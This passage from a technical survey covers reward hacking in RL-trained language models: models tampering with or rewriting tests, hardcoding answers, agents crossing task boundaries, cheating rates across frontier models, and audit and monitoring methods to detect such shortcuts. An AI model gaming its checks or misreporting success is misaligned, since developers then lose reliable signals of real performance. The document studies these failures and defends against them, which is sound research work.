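Next they added a common preliminary step, in which the models learn to imitate a stronger one. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter kept those attempts because they passed.

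After imitation training alone, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then made cheating common in several of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six that had rarely cheated before, ended up cheating on 96.3 per cent of problems. As cheating spread, true success levelled off in some models and fell in others. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models cheated on less than 20 per cent of problems.

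To test whether the cheats in the imitation data were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero and true success reached about 78 per cent, even though the loophole was still there. In other runs, they used 2,000 imitation examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. Models trained on more cheats generally started cheating sooner.

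This fits the growth rule for strategies, under which a strategy the model never uses stays unused. A few examples are enough to get one started.

Khalifa and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3 per cent of problems when it always chose its most probable next token, and on 85.0 per cent when it sampled normally. A policy that had fully collapsed onto one response would cheat equally often either way, so this difference is weak evidence for the collapse they infer from it. Better evidence is that more than 99.9 per cent of the model's cheats used the same method even when it sampled, which means it was nearly certain how it would cheat, though slightly less certain to cheat at all.

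### Why rare shortcuts take over

A model can take some shortcuts without access to the test. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, using two small Qwen3 models and two kinds of loophole. In one setup, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program earned full reward if it passed either those examples or the complete hidden set.

At the start of training, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary failed attempts. Far fewer plainly stored the expected answers, such as one that returned the right number for three particular inputs and zero for everything else. But programs of this kind came to dominate training, likely because stored answers always pass the examples and the same trick works on the next problem. A mistaken method passes only when its mistake happens not to affect the examples.

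The researchers marked the point at which at least half the rollouts were cheating. A policy that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner, but sampling more rollouts per problem could make it arrive earlier. If one rollout in a hundred uses the shortcut, a group of 16 has about a 15 per cent chance of including at least one such rollout, and a group of 64 has about a 47 per cent chance. If that rollout is the only one in its group to pass, GRPO reinforces it strongly, with an advantage of about +3.9 in a group of 16.

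Cheating also became dominant earlier when training started with the easy problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together late in training, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the shortcut. Four orders that they chose with the help of a simulator delayed the halfway point by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four simpler orders, but did not remove the loophole.

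### Whether the habit carries over

A shortcut is a bigger problem if it also works outside the environment where the model learned it, so Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They then used another model, GPT-5-nano, to check whether each program that passed the visible tests was a cheat.

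| Model | Before any of this training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

Qwen3-8B went from 3 per cent after imitation to 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. The models had mostly learned to tamper with the test, but on HumanEval they stored the answers to the visible tests instead. They seem to have carried over a general tendency to exploit the check, as well as the specific tricks they had learned.

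The percentages cover only programs that passed the visible tests. If training also made a model worse at honest programming, the share of cheats would rise even if their number didn't. The judge's labels matched human labels fairly well.

Larger experiments have had similar results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in coding environments with loopholes, then testing it on new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. The model still cheated when it had been given a set of character traits beforehand.

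In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated ones, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. The coding environments were real ones from Anthropic's own training, but the team first gave the model hints about how to cheat, as they explain in a passage quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*.

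Cheating can also spread between tasks with no further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments in which agents could see one another's work. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. The second figure is high, though Vaid had told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

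### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates now vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same results, gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

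Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a broad definition of cheating, which includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad work, but it differs from using a list of trains to pass a verifier without doing the task.

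The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's ranking and had different tasks, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether cheating has become rarer.

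The two tests also don't show how much of the cheating comes from reinforcement learning, since the models differ in many other ways, and neither test measures confidence. A model may cheat often while having only a slight preference for cheating each time. It may also be badly overconfident in its honest answers even if it rarely cheats. Asking the models afterwards doesn't settle how confident they were, because AISI found that they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

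## Has the model gained ability, or only certainty?

A language model's answer to the same question varies from one sample to the next, so a benchmark score partly measures how often a right answer comes up. Training can raise the score by making the model give correct answers it could already produce more often, even if it can't solve anything new. Researchers try to separate this effect from new ability by giving the model k attempts at each question and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

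Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each of them 30 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 51% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 50% |

Average accuracy has risen by half, but the model can no longer solve a problem that it used to solve. When each model gets only two attempts, the untrained model already does slightly better.

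### Starting models overtake at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The study compared open Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions trained by RLVR, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. Tests on code and on problems with images showed the same trend.

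In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, RLVR increased both the number of problems a model almost always solved and the number it never solved. Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

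"Never solved" means only that no sampled attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the starting models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. As evidence, they show that a starting model gave a high average probability to each token in its trained version's solutions. But they checked only two problems, and a per-token average can be high even when the whole solution is very improbable.

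When k is large, a model also has many chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, although the AIME sample is tiny.

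### Longer training and help from a teacher

Tu and colleagues collect several replies to this finding. One group trained for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets, and reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not. The gains were largest where the starting model had struggled. Another group gave extra reward to correct proofs that the model considered unlikely, because GRPO tends to reinforce what is already probable. This improved theorem proving when the model had multiple attempts. A third reply uses a stricter pass@k, which counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also valid. RLVR often looks better on this measure, particularly when the training also rewarded the reasoning.

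*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond a model's limit, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, who found that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k at every k. The teacher can supply a new way to solve a problem, and reinforcement learning can then make the model use it reliably.

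There is also some evidence of new ability without a teacher. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after training with correct rewards on freshly generated calculations, beat its best-of-16 score from before training. The model can't have memorised the answers because the problems were new, though a best-of-16 score is easier to beat than a best-of-256 score.

Yue and colleagues' result is therefore best read as describing ordinary RLVR on fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025, not as a limit on reinforcement learning. Part of the remaining dispute is about what "new ability" means. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 100,000 to one in two, the change will almost certainly look like a new ability in a test with 256 attempts. Someone who sampled a million answers from the starting model could call it sharpening.

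### When more certainty is worth having

A user who asks only once benefits when the answer is right more often, whether the model has gained ability or only certainty. In the two-problem example, training raises this user's chance of a right answer from 30 per cent to 45. The untrained model has a 99.7 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 samples, but that helps only if someone can recognise the correct one. A proof checker or a thorough set of tests can do that, but a person asking for advice usually can't. A majority vote could find a correct answer that appears 30 per cent of the time if the wrong answers differ from one another, but it would rarely find one that appears 1 per cent of the time.

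Losing the second problem matters more for later training. At a 30 per cent success rate, 94 per cent of groups of eight rollouts contain a success for GRPO to reinforce, but no group does once the success rate falls to zero. The model may also now give the same wrong answer to that problem every time, so the user gets no warning that it is wrong.

### Random rewards that raised scores

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy before this training was 49.4 per cent.

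| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The starting model's majority answer | +27.1 points |
| A chosen wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer inside a box | +13.8 points |

The box is a formatting command that mathematics models often use to mark their final answer. Rewarding wrong answers makes some sense because they were answers the model already tended to give. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct and came from largely sound reasoning. The coin-toss reward is harder to explain because it did not depend on the reply.

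Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with random or wrong-answer rewards. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards clearly worked better than the others on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a habit from pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's replies contained Python code, even though the model could not run it. In their table, replies with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 35.0 per cent for replies in words alone. Training with random rewards raised the share of replies with code to 95.6 per cent.

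The best evidence comes from an experiment without training. When the researchers made every reply begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, about half the gain from training on correct answers. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

However, reasoning in code can't be the only useful habit. Rewarding wrong answers still helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when replies containing Python earned no reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that such rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, although the model almost never reasons in code.

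### Why a coin toss might favour a habit

With random rewards, a rollout's expected advantage is zero, so any consistent change in the policy must come from something else. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which leaves tokens that are already likely more room to increase in probability. In their main comparison, accuracy and code use rose with clipping but not without it, though results in further runs without clipping went up or down by chance. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, gives clipping as the explanation and adds that gains from random rewards need not mean the model has become more capable.

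Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. Accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on. Entropy also rose without clipping, so the model could improve while becoming less certain.

They also calculate that the raw training signal is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than their experiments because, under random rewards, the raw signal averages out to zero over many rollouts, while even a small bias from clipping can accumulate.

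Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because these produce fewer wrong replies that could be rewarded by accident. They put the expected damage at n(G − n)/G when n of G rollouts are correct. This gives 3 whether 12 or 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, so the formula by itself doesn't favour the stronger model. They also prove that accidental rewards for wrong replies make up a smaller part of the damage in stronger models. But they measure damage against what correct rewards would have taught, so reducing it explains why a model loses less, not why it improves.

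### Leaked questions and the starting model

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.60 per cent of them, compared with 3.80 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct rewards gave steady gains on freshly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

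Leaked questions can't explain every case, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers took two snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from soon afterwards, when the training data had become more task-focused. They trained both snapshots on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

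| Source of rollouts | Snapshot trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier snapshot | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later snapshot | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more regardless of the rollouts used. The number of wrong replies rewarded by chance was the same for both, so Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain the difference.

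The best runs make random reward look more effective than it is, though. In the second row, the run that reached 80 per cent accounts for 66.5 of the roughly 72 points gained across all 16 runs. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, which the random reward was supposed to avoid using. Still, test noise alone can't raise a score from 13.5 to 80 per cent, so the random updates must occasionally have brought out an ability that the later snapshot already had.

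The prompt matters too. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23 per cent.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open, partly because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping settings. There is better evidence that the starting model affects the result than there is for any one mechanism. Accuracy before training is a poor guide to how a model will respond, since two OLMo snapshots that both began at 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with correct rewards. The small Llama model that Rahman and colleagues trained further needed written-out reasoning to benefit from scarce or unreliable rewards, and the mathematical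 text strengthened the effect.

### Unequal attempts and weak baselines

Some reported gains come from how the models are compared rather than from the training. If a paper reports pass@4 for a trained model and pass@1 for its starting model, accuracy can appear to rise from 30 per cent to 76 per cent even if training changed nothing. Tu and colleagues recommend giving both models the same number of attempts, k, and plotting their scores over a range of k.

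Pass@64 is also easy to confuse with avg@64, the average accuracy over 64 attempts. Averaging makes a score steadier without inflating it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so if a model solves each one 40 per cent of the time, its score has a standard error of about 9 points in a single run and about 1 point when averaged over 64 runs. When Tu and colleagues re-tested published models under standard conditions, the results differed from the reported AIME 2024 scores by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.14 for Polaris-7B. These gaps combine the effects of differences in sampling, prompts and scoring, so they don't measure any one of those effects.

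A poor test of the starting model has a similar effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared scores in papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most of the seven papers they examined reported too low an accuracy for the starting model. Prompts can cause this. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen base models did substantially worse with the official chat template, so part of a later gain may come from learning to handle the template.

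### The program that reads the answer

An *answer extractor* is the part of a marking program that finds the answer in a reply. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B ends its reply to a multiple-choice question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RLVR, the model gives the same answer but puts the B in a box. A program whose extractor looks only for a box marks the first reply wrong and the second right.

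On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, Lyu applied several extractors to the same stored replies:

| Where the extractor looks | Apparent gain from RLVR |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | +30.6 points |
| In a box or an explicit statement in the text (Lyu's own) | +9.8 points |
| In a box, then for letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Even the 9.8-point gain is probably too high, because Lyu's extractor missed some of the starting model's answers. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points with public extractors to 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82 per cent of the apparent gain came from the format. When language models read a sample of the replies instead, the share was 77 per cent.

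The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. In free-form mathematics, it almost disappeared because the models boxed nearly all their answers both before and after training. It was also close to zero for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models. Lyu generated new replies with new prompts, so the 82 per cent doesn't apply directly to any published score.

If the same extractor supplies both the reward and the test score, the model learns the extractor's mistakes and the test can't reveal them. A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K illustrates this, though it used only one random seed. One version of the reward accepted a reply if the correct number appeared anywhere in it, even in the working. Accuracy rose by 12 points under that rule, but by only 8 when the last number in the reply was taken as the answer. In another run, the reward depended only on putting an answer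 inside the requested tags. The share of replies that did so rose from 44 to 100 per cent, while accuracy fell from 23 to 2.5 per cent.

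## Which signals during training show that reward and outcome have parted?

A developer who watched only the reward in that last run would have thought it a success. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in RLHF, where neither the reward nor the KL divergence reveals falling quality, because the divergence stays within the developer's limit. A separate quality check would reveal the fall, but according to the paper, production teams often skip it or run it only on the final model.

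### An audit that never feeds the reward

The audit starts before training, when the developer writes down the intended outcome and how to judge it, because someone who has seen the trained model's outputs may be tempted to adjust the definition to fit them. For a coding task, the outcome might be that a program passes a complete hidden set of tests and a reviewer finds no stored answers in the code. The check only has to cover a few hundred outputs at a time, so the developer can use a slow, expensive method. It shouldn't share an answer extractor or a judge model with the reward, or it will miss the same mistakes.

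At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), the developer draws a random sample of outputs and records each one's reward, whether it achieves the intended outcome, and how confident the policy was. The sample has to include outputs that earned full reward, because all the false positives are among them and a developer who debugs by reading only failures will miss them.

Suppose auditors grade 400 outputs at each checkpoint, and every correct output also passes the automatic check. If the gap between reward and outcome is 13 points at one checkpoint, 52 incorrect outputs passed the check, and the gap's standard error is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 400), or 1.7 points. If the gap is 20 points at a later checkpoint, its standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400), or 2.0 points. The 7-point increase has a standard error of √(1.7² + 2.0²), or about 2.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The true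 increase is probably between 2 and 12 points.

If the automatic check also rejects some good outputs, the variance per output is a + b − (a − b)², where a is the share of false positives and b is the share of false negatives. With 3 per cent false negatives at both checkpoints, the standard error of the change rises to 3.1 points.

It helps to track the gap between reward and true success as well as true success itself, as the earlier example of a sound method competing with a shortcut shows. Over four rounds, the shortcut's share of attempts rises from 20 to 31 per cent. Reward rises from 83 to 84.6 per cent while true success falls from 70 to 64.6 per cent, so the gap grows from 13 to 20 points. The fall in true success is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance, but the change in the gap is 2.7 standard errors. The gap is less noisy because reward and outcome are scored on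 the same outputs, which cancels much of the random variation from sampling.

All of this assumes 400 separate prompts. The auditors would learn less from eight rollouts on each of 50 prompts, because a policy that cheats on a prompt once will often cheat on it again. If the correlation between rollouts from the same prompt is 0.3, the 400 rollouts give only as much information as 400 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 129, independent outputs.

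Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If the alarm threshold is two standard errors above the gap's starting level, each check has about a 2.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, and 20 independent checks have a 37 per cent chance of at least one. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts the chance over 20 checks to about 3 per cent. Audits can also miss a shortcut that the model is using. If 0.75 per cent of outputs use one, about one in twenty samples of 400 outputs will contain none of them.

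The audit can also focus on outputs whose reward has risen. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each output with the model's reply to the same prompt before reinforcement learning. Its *newly rewarded failure rate* is the share of outputs scoring higher than those earlier replies that are reward hacking. In one run, a small model that reads images had to either answer or refuse each question, and the reward favoured refusals. A much larger model, used only for evaluation, judged 42.6 per cent of all outputs to be reward hacking, and the rate was higher among newly rewarded outputs.

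The higher rate could appear without any training, although Yao and colleagues take it as confirmation that training creates failures. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's outputs earn the reward by hacking, 40 per cent earn it legitimately and 40 per cent earn no reward. When two independent samples from this model differ in reward, the rewarded one is a hack 20/60, or 33 per cent, of the time. A fair baseline would therefore compare two samples from the starting model. The judge's quality scores fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale, which is better evidence of harm in this run.

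### Reading the three curves together

Reward, outcome and confidence are best plotted on one chart. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) clearly shows the first two diverging. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. A program could also trick these tests, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to everything. The pass rate on these tests climbed to 86 per cent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, leaving a gap of 74 points.

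Outright hacks, which scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones, became common only in the final sixty steps. Before that, a growing number of programs passed the incomplete tests but only part of the complete set. An audit that counted only outright hacks would have missed these programs.

The table lists common patterns and what to check next.

| Reward | Audited outcome | Confidence | Likely cause | Next check |
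|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises about as much | Rises, mostly on right answers | Sound learning | Audit unfamiliar questions |
| Flat | Flat | Rises on right answers, steady on wrong ones | Harmless sharpening | Compare pass@k with the starting model |
| Rises | Flat or falling on the same outputs | Often rises on wrong answers too | Shortcut | Read the outputs that earn the reward but fail the audit |
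| Rises on training questions, flat on new ones | Follows the reward on both sets | Rises on both sets | Overfitting | Try more varied training questions |
| Steady | Jumps or drops between two audits | Steady | Broken audit | Re-mark stored outputs from an earlier checkpoint |

To tell a shortcut from overfitting, the developer has to audit outputs on both training questions and new ones. With a shortcut, reward is higher than the actual outcome on the same outputs, whereas an overfitted policy solves its training questions but does worse on new ones.

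Re-marking old outputs is a good test of the audit because the outputs are fixed, so any change in their marks must come from the auditors, their instructions or their software. But if the audit has shared the reward's flaw from the start, the curves will look exactly as they would if the model were learning properly, so it's worth having people re-mark a few outputs by hand.

Two causes can also act at once. In Beigi and colleagues' run, the policy was still getting better at the real task while the first half-correct programs spread.

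### What the cheap signals can show

Most training software already logs entropy, KL divergence and output length. These cost almost nothing, but none of them measures the outcome.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes falling entropy as a feedback loop. As a policy narrows, it explores less, finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower range of behavior, until it is confident and no longer learns. But entropy also falls in healthy runs, as it did in the example of the two coding strategies when the reward measured true success.

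Experimental evidence is mixed on whether low entropy signals worse performance. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that an early collapse in entropy generally went with worse test results. Raising the weight of an entropy bonus from 0.001 to 0.005 kept entropy up and improved accuracy. But Chen and colleagues point to several studies in which reducing entropy helped. In He and colleagues' comparisons, base models began with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but did worse under majority-vote training.

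Runs can also fail while entropy rises. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that filtering out more of the updates that lowered entropy made it grow faster, and that training collapsed after about 150 steps. The paper counts a run as collapsed if the reward more than halves within 50 steps and stays down for at least ten. That is a reasonable test for instability, but it will never detect a successful shortcut, because the reward stays high.

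Agreement among rollouts has a similar weakness, because it rises both when a policy learns the right answer and when it settles on a wrong one. Under a majority-vote reward, agreement is the reward, so tracking it adds no information. A sudden jump in KL divergence, like the one in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run, is more informative. But a policy can learn a shortcut while staying fairly close to its starting point, so a smooth KL curve doesn't rule one out.

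Changes in length and repetition are useful signals mainly when the reward formula gives a reason to expect them, as with rewards for the model's own certainty. Otherwise they are ambiguous. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) treats shrinking reasoning as a sign that an agent has stopped responding to its situation, and reasoning shrank in all eight training runs plotted in the paper. But one of those runs used the paper's own remedy for the problem, and a model may also write less because it has become more efficient.

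Their main contribution is a test for whether replies still depend on the question. Entropy can't measure this. If a policy has two stock lines of reasoning and picks one at random whatever the question, its entropy on each question is 1 bit. A policy that chooses at random between two sound solutions to the question it was asked also has an entropy of 1 bit. The formula behind the test is

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

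where X is the question and Z the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety within a question, which entropy logs measure. I(X; Z), the *mutual information*, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which question prompted it. It is zero for the policy with stock lines.

Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate how much a policy's reasoning depends on the question. They compute the probability the policy assigns to each piece of reasoning after every question in a batch, then count how often the question that produced the reasoning gives the highest probability. With 64 questions, a policy that ignores the question would score 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles and other tasks, this score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

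Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a modest rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A reply could also pass the test by copying names and numbers from the question and then ignoring them. It makes sense to track how often the most common final answer appears across different questions as well. This would immediately catch a policy that answers 1 to everything or nearly always picks the same letter.

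### Confidence on wrong answers

Average calibration error is a poor warning signal because it can fall when accuracy rises, even if the policy has become more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a policy is 90 per cent confident in every answer and right half the time, so its calibration error is 0.40. After training, it is 95 per cent confident in every answer and right 70 per cent of the time, so the error falls to 0.25.

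The positive calibration error that Ma and colleagues report doesn't reveal this either. Every answer in the example is overconfident, so this error also falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

A chart of average confidence on wrong answers should also show how many wrong answers there are. Here, average confidence rises from 90 to 95 per cent, while the number of wrong answers falls from 50 to 30 in every hundred. The wrong answers at the two checkpoints may also be to different questions. If training corrects the answers that the policy was unsure about, average confidence in the remaining mistakes rises even if the policy is no surer of any of them. To rule this out, the developer can compare confidence on questions that the policy got wrong at both checkpoints.

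For a model trained on human preferences, the equivalent curve is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approve. It takes more work to collect, but the policy's own probabilities can't replace it.

### Finding the onset from the logs

Several groups have tried to detect a shortcut from the training run without a full audit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built runs in which they knew when it began. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a judge model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. They tracked two quantities at each step:

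- G, the average reward with the bonus minus the average reward without it
- M, the percentage of high-scoring outputs that had the feature

They smoothed both signals and defined the onset as the first step at which both passed their thresholds. To make that step less arbitrary, they repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and kept the most common result. The two signals are less independent than they look, because G is half the share of all outputs that earned the bonus.

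Six of the eight runs developed the shortcut, starting between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good replies during the first 60 steps. The policy took more than 450 steps to adopt self-praise, which was more common in poor replies. This suggests checking early which superficial features go with high scores, though the pattern rests on six runs.

Detectors then had to find the onset from the prompts, outputs and total scores alone. Two monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six shortcuts. The best version of an agent that compared early outputs with late ones found all six, with an average error of 20 steps. A single reply that praises itself looks harmless, and the problem shows only when nearly all the later replies do it. Every run in the comparison contained a shortcut, so it didn't measure how often the agent would raise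 a false alarm.

Other methods test for shortcuts hidden behind plausible reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduces TRACE, which cuts the reasoning off at different points and makes the model answer. If a small part of the reasoning is enough to earn the reward, the model may have taken the answer from somewhere else, such as a leaked problem number, or the question may be easy.

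Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compute how each output would change the model's weights if the model trained on it. They compress these changes and sort them into two clusters, then inspect 16 outputs from each to see which cluster contains the cheats. On coding problems with leaked hints, the method scored about 80 per cent on F1, which combines the share of cheats found with the share of flagged outputs that are cheats. TRACE scored about 60 per cent, and a model that read the reasoning scored about 10 per cent. The method became less accurate once more than 90 per cent of outputs were cheats, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. It would also divide the outputs of an honest run into two groups, so the inspection is needed to tell whether either group contains cheats.

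A few signals appear before the shortcut is common. Beigi and colleagues showed every checkpoint the same set of programs and asked whether each program solved its task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model first became better at recognising correct programs, then at predicting the tests, and then at explaining how to exploit them. High scores on these questions predicted later hacking even when current hacking was rare. But the scores stayed high after the researchers switched to a sound reward and hacking stopped, so they are evidence that a model can exploit the tests, but not that it currently does.

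*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of hacking often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its final output. The evidence comes from one benchmark and a few model families.

A checkpoint with little reward hacking can be misleading, because the hacking may return later. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models edit the tests that graded their code. In the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their programs failed the rewritten tests too. They went back to solving the problems until about step 25, then started rewriting the tests again, this time so that any program would pass. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model. Activation along an internal direction associated with shortcuts rose with the hacking rate, even though Wu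 and Tang had derived that direction from ordinary sentences unrelated to code.

Developers can also plan in advance when to audit. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when cheating would take over in a 4-billion-parameter one. Its prediction of the typical onset was off by 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Onset varied a lot between repeats of the same run, so developers should start frequent audits well before the predicted step. The simulator also needs examples of the loophole, so it can't predict cheating that uses an unknown one.

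### Stopping on the audited outcome

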